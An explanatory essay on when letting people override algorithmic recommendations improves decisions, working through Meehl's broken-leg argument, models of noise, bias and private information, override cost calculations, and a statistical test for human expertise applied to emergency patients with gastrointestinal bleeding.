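# When letting people override an algorithm improves decisions

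## What an override is and why people disagree about allowing it

Courts, hospitals, lenders and employers use algorithms to predict how a case will turn out or to recommend what to do. Many of these systems let a person decide otherwise, and a decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. People have argued over whether to allow overrides since at least the 1940s, when sociologists and psychologists debated a version of the question for parole and psychiatric treatment.

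Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a recent case in a Henderson, Nevada, emergency room from the perspective of the nurse, Adam Hart. An elderly woman had arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol required giving flagged patients intravenous fluids immediately. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and concluded that her kidneys could not cope with the extra fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital declined to comment on the case, and nobody knows how the woman would have done on fluids. The case therefore proves little about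 whether nurses in general should overrule alerts, but it illustrates most of the terms this section needs to introduce.

### Terms and notation

An algorithm is any rule or model that turns recorded inputs into a prediction or a recommended decision. It can be a points formula that a clerk adds up on paper or a large AI model. In Henderson, the algorithm was the sepsis alert together with the protocol that turned the alert into an order. An override is a final decision by a person that differs from what the algorithm recommended. Discretion is the freedom to override, so a loan officer who accepts every recommendation for a year may still have full discretion. Final authority is the right to make the decision that takes effect. In Henderson, the physician had final authority. Hart could refuse the protocol's order, but he could not order the dopamine himself.

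Private information is anything with predictive value that the person knows and the algorithm does not use. It need not be secret. The catheter was in plain view, but it counted as private information because the order for fluids did not reflect it.

People bring error as well as information. Noise is unwanted variation in human judgments of cases that deserve the same answer. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that judges gave longer juvenile sentences after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly. Bias is error that leans consistently in one direction, as when a lender underrates every applicant from one part of town. Algorithms can be biased too. A fixed formula has no noise, since the same inputs always give the same output, but some AI models vary from one run to the next.

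Four symbols make the rest easier to state:

- X is what both the person and the algorithm see.
- V is what only the person sees.
- Y is the outcome.
- a(X) is the algorithm's prediction of Y.

If Y is a yes-or-no event, a(X) is a probability. Two cases with the same X get the same a(X), however much they differ in V. The best forecast anyone could make from everything available is P(Y = 1 | X, V), the chance of the event given both X and V; the best an algorithm can do is P(Y = 1 | X). Where V has no bearing on Y beyond what X already covers, the two are equal, and a person has nothing to add to a well-built algorithm. (A badly built one is another matter, since a person may then make better use of X.)

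### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the standard example of when to override an algorithm in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl retell it in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). In their version, a sociologist's equation for how people spend their leisure gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast. Anyone would reject the prediction, because the equation has no term for broken legs.

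Meehl's book compared clinical prediction, in which a specialist weighs the facts in his head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines them. In the earliest comparison, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable or unfavourable for each of 3,000 Illinois parolees. His count predicted who would fail markedly better than prison psychiatrists did. By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, and the formula had equalled or beaten the clinicians in essentially all of them. Meehl restated the case with the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust in 1989. Grove and Meehl then reported on 136 studies, counting a gap of roughly 60% correct against 50% as a win. The formula won in 64, the clinicians won in 8, and the two were about level in 64. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all of the formula's data and more. *The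 Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) summarises a 2006 review of 48 predictions, in which statistical methods did better in 52%, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were level in 38%.

Grove and Meehl used this record to warn that the broken legs clinicians think they see tend not to be there. In yes-or-no predictions, the clinician and the formula are right equally often when they agree, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were right in most of those cases, they would beat the formula overall, and they do not. The conclusion goes a little further than the tally allows, because in the 64 studies that ended in a tie, clinicians must have been right about as often as wrong when they departed from the formula. The comparison also did not require clinicians to have seen the formula's answer, so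 some of these departures were disagreements and not overrides.

On this account, the broken-leg example misleads people because it is unusually clear. Anyone can check a hip cast, and everyone knows that a person wearing one will probably not go out for the evening. A parole board that senses a change of heart in a prisoner has neither a reliable fact nor a reliable link between the fact and the outcome. Jason Collins argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* that people step in too often because they see broken legs everywhere.

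Grove and Meehl also saw that the warning might backfire. Clinicians sometimes depart from the formula because they have noticed something special, a "broken leg". Perhaps more often, they depart from it because they weigh the same facts with worse weights, and inconsistently from case to case. A few good departures could then be hidden in the totals by many bad ones. In that case, telling clinicians to stop acting on broken legs would lower their accuracy, because they would lose the good departures and still weigh the usual facts badly. The remedy would be to follow the equation as a rule and set a high threshold for departing from it. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had examined this.

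### Three reasons for an override

Suppose a bail algorithm predicts the chance that a defendant will miss court, a(X), and recommends detention whenever that chance is above 30%. For one defendant it predicts 35%, but the judge releases him.

She may make a different prediction. If she knows that the missed court dates in his file all fell during a hospital stay, she may put the risk at 15%, and under the algorithm's own rule he should go free. Hart refused for the same kind of reason. He wanted the patient to recover, which was the protocol's purpose, but he expected the fluids to have a different effect.

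Or she may accept the 35% but apply a different threshold or goal. For example, she may think that only a risk above 50% justifies jail before trial, or she may give weight to the defendant's children, whom the algorithm's designers did not consider.

The override could also be a mistake. She has no information that the algorithm lacks and accepts the 30% line, but she takes the defendant's calm manner as a sign of reliability, although manner predicts nothing, or she feels lenient that morning.

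In each case, the court file shows a recommendation to detain and a decision to release. With enough cases, counting missed appearances can separate useful predictions from mistakes. But this measure will wrongly make the judge with the higher threshold appear mistaken. The defendants she releases at 35% risk will miss court more often, on average, than those the algorithm would have released, which she expected and accepted. Counting missed appearances can't show whether she had the authority to set her own threshold, which is a question of law and delegation.

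McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, make the same distinction in a model of hiring. A company's algorithm makes a recommendation about each applicant, and the manager's decision may depend on that recommendation, on private information and on private preferences unknown to the company. The company wants the manager to use the information but may well not want the preferences to affect the decision, and a single right to override allows both.

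### Two questions that sound alike

Most of the older research compared people with algorithms to see which made better decisions. A designer considering whether to allow overrides needs to know whether allowing them improves the result, and these two questions can have different answers.

Suppose that in 1,000 yes-or-no cases, an algorithm alone would be right 800 times and a person alone 700 times. Say they disagree in 300 cases, and the person is right in 100 of those and the algorithm in 200. If she overrides the algorithm every time she disagrees, the final decisions are right 700 times, the same as if she had worked without the algorithm. If she overrides it only in 50 cases where she has a definite fact to go on, and is right in 35 of them, the total rises to 820. Her own forecasts are no better than before, but overriding now helps because she is selective about when she does it.

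In an example from Alur and colleagues, using the notation above, the outcome is Y = X + V + ε₁, where ε₁ is chance. The algorithm sees only X and predicts X. The expert sees both X and V but registers only whether each is positive or negative, and her forecast also contains random error, ε₂, so she predicts sign(X) + sign(V) + ε₂. Suppose X, V and ε₂ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and leave aside ε₁, which adds the same amount to everyone's error. The algorithm's average squared error is then 1.00 and the expert's is about 1.81. Yet a statistician can reduce the error to about 0.68 by starting with X and adding 0.4 times the part of the expert's forecast that X does not explain. Although the expert forecasts much worse than the algorithm, her knowledge could still remove nearly a third of its error, but not if she always replaced its forecast with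 her own.

Three questions are separate: whether the person forecasts better than the algorithm, whether she knows something useful, and whether the right to override gets that knowledge into the decision without adding too much error. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* that managers should often ask whether human judgment can improve on the best algorithm they could feasibly deploy, not which is more accurate on average. In their data on emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, a standard risk score was highly competitive with the physicians, but among patients with the same score, the physicians' decisions still helped to predict who would come to harm.

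### The case on each side

People who want to keep the right to override argue that a(X) leaves out relevant information. Ziad Obermeyer, a professor of health policy at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models work mostly from electronic records, which omit details like how a patient walks or answers questions. More data would narrow that gap but not close it. Grove and Meehl themselves grant that there may be many facts, each too rare to include in the formula, that together identify a sizeable group of cases where the formula should be overridden. Just ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations. Formulas also become outdated. Recht points out that medical risk assessments can stay unchanged for decades, though they lose their usefulness within years.

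Recht also objects to the evidence itself. Once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average over many cases, and the clinician and the formula use the same data, the best prediction for each case depends only on the scoring rule and on how often the event occurs among cases with those data. Statistical methods estimate such rates, so the comparison favours them from the start. This argument doesn't cover broken-leg cases, where the clinician knows something the formula doesn't. Recht also complains that the person whose case it is cares about that case and not about the average, and that a doctor or judge may consider benefits the score omits. On the first point, Grove and Meehl argued that a patient who asks how often a risky operation works would not be content to hear that she is unique. Their reply seems right about prediction, but it doesn't address the omitted benefits.

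The case against overrides starts with the fact that people who are allowed to make good overrides can also make bad ones. Extra information has often failed to help people. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted first-year grades using test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. An equation with two variables matched their accuracy for women and beat it for men. *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it* (Collins, 2018) quotes at second hand the sociologist Chris Snijders, who found that experts with access to a model usually do better than experts without it but worse than the model alone.

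People can contribute private information without having the final authority. A clinician, for example, can rate what she sees, and the formula can use her rating as an input. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman held that people supply useful impressions but combine them poorly, and he told MIT Sloan, "You can combine humans and machines, provided that machines have the last word." He made an exception for emergencies, such as when a bank employee notices that a borrower the computer has approved has a past arrest for fraud, and that exception is an override. Kahneman thought such cases were rare, so his disagreement with people who favor overrides is partly about how often these cases occur and partly about whether people can identify them well enough for the gains to outweigh the added errors.

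Supporters and opponents of overrides can both cite the same study of bail decisions, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Of the judges it covers, 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted in Conversable Economist's *the benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025), attributes their success to private information, because they seem to know something about the defendant or the circumstances that the algorithm does not consider.

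## When the information gained outweighs the errors added

Whether an override improves a decision depends on how much knowledge and error the person brings to it, and on how far they move the decision. Forecasts of a quantity are the simplest example, because the person can change them by any amount.

### Correcting a numerical forecast

Suppose an algorithm forecasts how many loaves a bakery will sell each day. The manager knows about things the algorithm has no data on, such as a street fair or roadworks outside. In the earlier notation, sales are Y = a(X) + V + ε, where V is now the effect on sales of what only the manager knows, and ε is chance. V averages zero, since local events raise sales on some days and lower them on others. Its variance, the average of V², is S.

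The manager doesn't see V exactly. She perceives V + e + b. Here e is noise, which averages zero, has variance N and is unrelated to V, and b is a constant bias, such as a habit of expecting three loaves too many. She then moves the forecast by a fraction w of what she perceives. At w = 0 she leaves the algorithm's figure alone, and at w = 1 she replaces it with her own. Leaving out ε, the error that remains is

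V − w(V + e + b) = (1 − w)V − we − wb.

Squaring this and averaging over many days makes the cross terms vanish, because V and e average zero and are unrelated. The mean squared error is therefore

(1 − w)²S + w²(N + b²),

compared with S for the algorithm alone. The first term is the knowledge she leaves unused, and the second is the error she brings in. A little algebra shows that her adjustment helps only if w is below 2S/(S + N + b²), and that the best w is half of that, S/(S + N + b²).

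For example, if S = 9 and N = 16 with no bias, local events typically shift sales by about 3 loaves, and she typically misjudges the shift by about 4.

| Fraction moved (w) | Error from unused knowledge | Error from misperception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.18 | 6.05 | 0.52 | 6.57 |
| 0.36 | 3.69 | 2.07 | 5.76 |
| 0.72 | 0.71 | 8.29 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 16.00 | 16.00 |

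If she replaces the forecast with her own, the error rises from 9 to 16. If she uses the same knowledge to move it only 36% of the way to her own, the error falls to 5.76. Replacing the forecast reduces the error only when S is larger than N + b², so a bakery that lets her only accept or replace it would conclude that she has nothing to offer. Moving too little is safer than moving too much, because she still gets three-quarters of the possible improvement at half the ideal fraction but none at double. The ideal fraction also depends on her evidence. The weight w should be larger for a fair she has seen ten times than for a hunch, so any constant weight will be wrong for some of her adjustments.

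Bias enters the formula in the same way as noise. A constant bias of three loaves adds 9 to N, which lowers the best w to 0.26 and raises the lowest possible error to 6.6. But the bakery can subtract a constant bias once it has measured it, which it can't do with noise because nobody knows which way the noise went on a given day.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) derives a weight of the same form, information divided by information plus noise, for people forecasting world events. It applies the model to a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. On a scale where 1 unit of information would mean omniscience, untrained individuals had about 0.32 of information and 1.02 of noise. "Superforecasters", the top 2% from the previous year, had 0.60 and 0.28 on the same 140 questions. By the formula, the right weight is about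 0.24 for the first group's impressions and 0.68 for the second's. These figures show how widely the right weight can vary, though they aren't estimates of S and N for overrides, because the forecasters had no algorithm to correct. For most groups, removing all the noise would have cut the average error score by about half, roughly twice as much as removing all the bias.

Satopää and colleagues also point out that noise is hard to measure, because a forecaster who knows how noisy her impressions are, and discounts them correctly, produces forecasts that look noise-free. The researchers' estimates therefore cover only the noise that forecasters fail to allow for. In the bakery, a manager who already moves the forecast by 0.36 of what she perceives has made the right discount, so a head office that shrank her adjustments again would lose useful information.

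N also depends on what people are asked for. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking only how much the algorithm should adjust for information it doesn't use. In both cases the answer goes into the algorithm as an input. A manager who gives a complete forecast has to weigh weekdays, seasons and past sales in her head, as the algorithm already does, and she does it inconsistently. If that inconsistency adds 24 to the noise of 16, the lowest error she can help to reach rises from 5.76 to 7.35. Both the paper's proofs and its experiments with students and online workers show that asking for the adjustment alone gives better predictions. The advantage grows as people handle the data the algorithm already has less consistently. It shrinks as they become less reliable about their private information, because there is then less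 useful information to preserve.

### Rare exceptions

Many decisions are yes or no, such as whether a bank pays out a loan. Suppose an algorithm has approved 1,000 loans and 20 of them are frauds. A loan officer who reviews the files catches 80% of the frauds (16) but also wrongly blocks 5% of the 980 honest borrowers (49). Her overrides create more mistakes than they correct, so they make the decisions worse overall if every mistake counts the same.

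She is good at this by ordinary standards, since she judges 80% of the frauds and 95% of the honest borrowers correctly. But honest borrowers outnumber frauds by 49 to 1, so her 5% error rate among them produces 49 of her 65 overrides, and only the other 16 are right. To break even, she could make no more than 16 false alarms among the 980 honest borrowers, a rate of about 1.6%.

In general, let π be the share of cases that are true exceptions, h the share of those she catches, and f the share of the other cases she wrongly overrides. Let G be the gain from a correct override and C the cost of a wrong one. Overrides help when πhG is greater than (1 − π)fC, or equivalently when

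f < h × π/(1 − π) × G/C.

The conclusion can change when one kind of error costs more than the other. If each fraud would cost the bank $20,000 and each honest borrower turned away would cost it $2,000 in lost interest, her 16 catches save $320,000 and her 49 false alarms cost $98,000. The bank should then let her override the algorithm, and it would come out ahead as long as her false-alarm rate stayed below about 16%.

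If she instead reviews 1,000 applications that the algorithm refused, of which 20 would have been repaid, then with the same skill and dollar amounts she approves 16 good loans worth $32,000 and 49 bad ones that lose $980,000. To break even, she could wrongly approve only one or two of the 980 bad applications. The share of her overrides that must be right is C/(G + C), which is 9% when she blocks approvals and 91% when she reverses refusals. Her actual share is 25%, so a bank could sensibly let her block approvals but not reverse refusals.

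She can also change her two rates by requiring stronger evidence before she overrides the algorithm. If she blocked a loan only when she found a forged document, she might catch 10 of the frauds with 3 false alarms, and her overrides would help even if missing a fraud and blocking a good loan were equally harmful. Grove and Meehl recommended a high threshold like this.

Independent confirmation works in a similar way. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. When only one of them has examined the patient, a flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83%. At the bank, if a second officer with the same skill had to agree to each override, the pair would catch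 about 13 of the 20 frauds and wrongly block only 2 or 3 borrowers. Both calculations assume the two judges make mistakes independently. If the same odd-looking payslip misleads both officers, the second check adds much less.

### Human limits on an algorithm's decisions

People often let an algorithm decide but set an upper or lower limit on its decision. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, worked out when such limits help. Their main example is a petrol-station manager who uses pricing software. The software recommends $5.10 a gallon, but a station around the corner charges $4.80, so she refuses to go above $5.00. The station charges the software's price or her cap, whichever is lower.

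Let x* be the best price, which neither she nor the software knows. The model assumes that losses never shrink as the price moves further from x* in either direction. A cap at or above x* can't do harm, because any price it cuts was too high and the cut brings it closer to x*. A cap below x* can turn a good price into a bad one. Chen and colleagues measure the overall benefit by comparing the loss at the software's price with the loss at the cap, counting only the occasions when the cap takes effect. Lowering the cap makes it take effect more often, but also makes it more likely to fall below x* and do harm.

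More data makes the software harder to improve on. Suppose it estimates an unknown quantity by averaging n past observations, each with variance σ², so that its mean squared error is σ²/n. A cap that doesn't depend on those data is sure to help if its mean squared error, when it is too low, is at most σ²/(2n). With σ = 10, a cap that is too low can miss by about 1 unit and still meet this condition if there are 50 observations, but by only 0.1 if there are 5,000. The manager's sense of a reasonable price doesn't improve as the software gets more data, so her cap eventually does more harm than good unless it is almost never too low. Similarly, in the bakery formula, if S shrinks towards zero while N stays fixed, the best w shrinks to zero too.

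This conclusion holds only if the software's error disappears with more data. More records of X improve the estimate of what X implies about Y, but they do not reveal V. A longer history of risk scores would not have shown what the physicians studied by Alur and colleagues could see. Chen and colleagues describe three conditions in which a human limit can help no matter how much data the software has.

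An override can help when the algorithm lacks an input, such as a competitor's price. Suppose a station sells 100 − 2p + q gallons an hour, where p is its own price and q is its rival's, in arbitrary units. If the two stations have always charged the same price, software with data only on p will estimate sales as 100 − p. It underestimates how many customers the station would lose by raising its price alone, because in the past the rival's price rose too. It recommends a price of 50. If the rival now charges 36, the station sells 36 gallons at 50 and takes in 1,800. A manager who matches the rival's price sells 64 gallons and takes in 2,304, almost the 2,312 that the best price would bring. Chen and colleagues prove that matching a cheaper rival raises revenue if past prices were on average at or above the competitive equilibrium and the rival's price is not now too far below it. At that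 equilibrium, neither station gains by changing its own price alone.

Software can also assume the wrong shape for demand. If it fits a straight line to a curve, more data will only bring it closer to the best price for the wrong line. A manager can avoid assuming a shape by finding which tested price earned the most and keeping the software's price between the tested prices on either side of it. If profit has a single peak and there are enough sales at each tested price, that range will contain the best price. But the limit often changes nothing. In the example that Chen and colleagues plot, the best price is 4 and the manager's range is 4 to 6, but the straight line gives about 5.05, which is already within the range. The manager here has no private information and is only making better use of X.

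The remaining condition is bad records. If 10% of past entries are 50 units too high, the software's predictions will settle 5 units too high, no matter how many entries it has. Suppose the true values never exceed 200. A cap of 195 is sometimes too low, but by at most 5 units, which is no more than the software's error, so any cap of 195 or more does no harm. A cap of 205 or more never takes effect. As the records get worse, the manager's cap can be less precise without doing harm.

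In all three conditions, better software is an alternative to a limit set by a person. A station could feed its rival's prices into the software, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods would fit the demand curve better and that statisticians have ways to reduce the effect of bad records. Their case for letting the manager set limits is strongest when she has bought software she can't alter and can't tell which fault it has.

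### When errors are not independent

The bakery formula assumed that the manager's noise is unrelated to V. The two are negatively related if she tends to understate large effects, and positively related if she tends to overstate them. Let k be the covariance between e and V, a measure of how far they move together. With no bias, the best w becomes (S + k)/(S + N + 2k), and the largest possible improvement becomes (S + k)²/(S + N + 2k). With S = 9 and N = 16 as before, that improvement is 3.24 when k is zero. A correlation of −0.5 between noise and V, which makes k equal to −6, cuts it to 0.69. A correlation of +0.5 raises it to 6.08. N is the same in all three cases, so a designer can't judge from N alone whether the manager's adjustments are worth having.

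Her errors may also be related to information the algorithm already uses. If the street fair happens every June and the forecast already allows for it, she will count it twice when she adds her own correction. Amin and colleagues model this mistake for a person who receives an AI system's advice and makes the final decision. They show that the change in the person's accuracy equals the gain from using the advice perfectly, minus a penalty for misusing it. The bakery figures split in the same way. Her knowledge could gain 3.24, but a full override moves the forecast too far, which adds a penalty of 10.24 and leaves a net loss of 7.

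In their model, the person treats the AI's advice as independent of her own evidence, although she already has some share of the evidence the AI used. The advice always makes her more accurate if that share is below half, but a weak AI makes her less accurate if it is above half. Suppose the share is 67% and her own evidence is as informative as what everyone knew beforehand. She then decides best alone until the AI's signal is about 0.7 times as precise as hers, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. She decides best with the advice from there until the signal is about 1.1 times as precise, and beyond that the AI alone does better than she does with its advice. The AI overtakes her only because she treats its advice as independent. A person who combined the two sources perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, however good it became. The forecast that AI will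 eventually do better alone therefore depends on people not learning to use its advice.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when an AI's input is guaranteed to improve on a person's own judgment if she doesn't know how good the AI is. This is the reverse of the manager's problem. If she knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth, any new information in them would help her. Without that knowledge, she is still guaranteed to benefit if the AI tracks the truth to at least some known degree and its errors don't tend to go the same way as hers. If they do, a guarantee is possible only when the shared error is small compared with the product of the AI's minimum informativeness and the share of her own signal that is noise, so a larger shared error requires a more informative AI or a noisier signal of her own.

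They then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 family. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96, and a cautious combination of the two forecasts was no more accurate than the human forecasts after recalibration. On the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and the combination cut the squared error by about 3%. Instructing the model to reason as a contrarian made the correlation on the experiments negative, but no other instruction they tried produced a negative correlation on either set. The ForecastBench figure probably overstates how similarly people and the model forecast. When an event happens that both forecasts rated unlikely, both are wrong in the same direction, even if they were based on entirely different evidence.

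The formula also uses one S and one N for every adjustment, an assumption that forecasting records can test. If V and the noise follow normal distributions and there is no bias, then for a given w, small and large adjustments should either both help on average or both hurt. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, an analysis of more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies, found that larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while smaller ones often damaged it. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* suggests that a large adjustment takes some nerve, so people make one only for a very good reason. On that reading, large and small adjustments come from different kinds of evidence and deserve different weights. In the same data, upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, as a constant optimistic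 b would produce.

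## What people know that the algorithm does not

The bakery manager knew about street fairs and roadworks. People in other jobs have several kinds of private information, some of which would be much easier than others to build into a better algorithm.

### Kinds of private information

Advisers can learn things about a student that grades and enrolment forms would not reveal. One adviser at Georgia State University learned that a student's health condition made it hard to walk far, and so planned a timetable of classes close to one another. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports the case, which comes from notes that advisers wrote after meetings.

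The algorithm also leaves out some facts that are on record. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies a risk score that helps child-protection workers in a Colorado county decide which reported families to investigate. The score depends mainly on a family's past contact with the agency. It does not take into account the allegation in the current call, because the text of new calls never reaches the state servers that compute the score. The workers hear that text read aloud before they look at the score.

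A person may also interpret the same data better than the algorithm does. For example, a radiologist may recognise a pattern in an X-ray that an algorithm given the same image has never learned. This is private information only in a loose sense, because her advantage is a better rule for interpreting the image, and a better algorithm could learn that rule without any new inputs.

Some events are too recent to appear in the training data. The Colorado score was built from referrals made between 2010 and 2014, but the county began its trial in November 2020, during the pandemic. School staff must report suspected abuse, so a worker in 2020 would know that a lack of reports from that spring, when schools were closed, was weak evidence that a child was safe. A model could not have learned this from the earlier referrals. New products cause a similar problem for retailers' forecasts.

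Finally, a person may know that an input is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault replaced some entries in families' histories with zeros, but hotline workers could look up the correct entries.

A fact that the algorithm leaves out may be in one patient's record but missing from another's. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the standard risk score for gastrointestinal bleeding does not include them. Alur and colleagues point out that a patient who has rarely seen a doctor may also have no record of taking them, so the emergency physician has to ask.

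### What better algorithms can take over

Information is private only relative to a particular algorithm's inputs. If a hospital added blood thinners to its risk score, the physician's knowledge that a patient takes them would no longer help her improve on the score.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) gives a non-medical example. People looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. A model used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72% of the time, against 67% for the best set of human guessers, but the guesses still helped predict success among groups that the model rated alike. The people could see the whole photograph, though a model that took the image itself as input would have had the same information.

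Many models can now do that, or can read a doctor's free-text notes, and recent comparisons suggest that people are losing their advantage in reading a case. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) compares an AI system called CaBot with *New England Journal of Medicine* case discussions, a demanding standard because in each one an expert physician reasons in print towards a diagnosis. Five physicians compared the experts' lists of possible diagnoses with CaBot's, without knowing which was which, and identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 attempts. On a subset of 22 cases, they rated CaBot's work higher for overall quality, justification, citations and reader engagement. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares another system, Doctorina, with eight physicians on primary-care cases. Doctorina's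 first-choice diagnosis matched the reference more often than any of the physicians' did, by 7 to 47 percentage points, though each comparison covers only about 30 cases.

These results concern cases that somebody has already written up, and are much less informative about facts that a person must first notice or ask about. Schechtman and colleagues accept that language models could collect some such facts from students, but they expect students to disclose sensitive matters more readily to someone they trust, and they point out that recording more about students reduces their privacy. The advisers' reasons also varied so much that a few extra database fields would have captured only some of them. In Colorado, a language model could presumably have read the allegations, but because of where the county kept its data, the text never reached the servers. How much human input still helps as models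 improve also depends on which cases people handle.

### A test for private information

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur and colleagues devised a test for whether the experts in a given job have private information. The test needs only past records of the algorithm's inputs (X), the outcome (Y) and the expert's prediction (Ŷ). Comparing the experts' accuracy with the algorithm's cannot show whether they have such information.

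The idea is to look at two patients with identical X, of whom the physician admitted one and sent the other home. If she knows nothing beyond X, it is a matter of luck which of the two she admitted, and exchanging her decisions should be as likely to improve her record as to spoil it. If exchanging them tends to spoil it, she was responding to something outside X. The hypothesis under test is that Ŷ carries no information about Y once X is known. The procedure has four steps:

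1. Find L pairs of cases that have the same X, or as nearly the same as possible.
2. Measure the experts' total error on these cases, for example by counting wrong decisions. Call it F₀.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are. Measure the total error again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say K = 1,000, to get errors F₁ to F_K.

The test statistic τ is the share of shuffled datasets in which the experts do at least as well as they really did:

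τ = (number of shuffles with F_k < F₀, plus about half of those with F_k = F₀) / K.

The half comes from settling each tie with a coin toss. If J shuffles count in this way, the p-value is (J + 1)/(K + 1). A small value means the experts would rarely have done so well by luck.

Suppose a hospital finds ten such pairs. In six of them, the physician treated both patients alike or both fared alike, so swapping the decisions leaves the number of errors unchanged. In each of the other four, one patient came to harm and the other did not, and the physician admitted just one of them. If she admitted the right one every time, each swap among these four pairs adds two errors. A shuffle then matches her record only if it swaps none of the four, which happens 1 time in 16. Half of those ties count, so τ is about 1/32 and the p-value about 0.03. Had she been wrong in one of the four, τ would have been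 3/16 and the p-value about 0.19. Only pairs in which both the decisions and the outcomes differ affect the result, and the test needs a fair number of them.

Pairing patients also distinguishes between having information that X lacks and making better use of X. Apart from noise, a physician who only makes better use of X will give the same prediction for two patients with identical X, so swapping her predictions changes nothing. She would fail the test even if she predicted more accurately than the algorithm.

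Exact matches become scarce when X is long or detailed, and pairs that match only roughly can produce false alarms. Alur and colleagues show that rough matching adds at most 1 − (1 − ε)^L to the chance of a false alarm. Here L is the number of pairs, and ε is how far the chance of the two predictions falling one way round rather than the other is from 50% in the worst pair. With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 10 percentage points for 10 pairs and 63 for 100. Adding pairs makes the test more sensitive but usually means accepting worse matches.

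### The bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for eight signs such as pulse, blood pressure and fainting, and uses the patient's sex to interpret one of them. The researchers treated a decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and have to come back within 30 days.

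| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Harmed patients admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Simple cut-offs on the score gave more correct decisions than the physicians did, mainly because the physicians admitted so many patients who turned out not to need admission. Yet the physicians easily passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2 (p < 0.001).

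One weakness is that the physician's decision to admit a patient may itself make "harm" more likely to appear in the data, because a patient at home cannot have an urgent procedure. At these hospitals, a separate specialist decided on the procedure, and the researchers counted patients who had to return, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Even if the result is sound, it does not show that the physicians should override the score. The test compares their decisions with a shuffled version of those decisions, not with the algorithm's. Shuffling does not change the number of admissions, so the test does not penalize the physicians for admitting too many people. The test also detects whether information exists, however little there is. Here it showed up in 42 pairs out of 1,000, and in 956 pairs a swap would have made no difference. With enough patients, a physician who knew one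 useful thing but made many mistakes could pass. A failed test may only mean that too few pairs were informative.

### Cases an algorithm cannot tell apart

A hospital that wants to use its physicians' knowledge needs to identify the patients about whom they know something that is not in the score. Comparing patients with identical inputs helps little, because most such groups are too small. In a sample of 2,893 of these patients, Alur and colleagues found 669 different combinations of the score's nine inputs, most shared by only a handful of people.

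Their solution is to form larger groups that "look the same" to every model the hospital might realistically use. Let 𝓕 be that class of models. A group S is indistinguishable if, for every model f in 𝓕,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number. Inside such a group, no model's predictions rise and fall with the outcome to any useful extent, so if the physician's do, she is adding something. It may be a fact outside X, or it may be a better reading of X than any model in 𝓕 can manage. The pairing test detects only extra facts, but this method picks up both.

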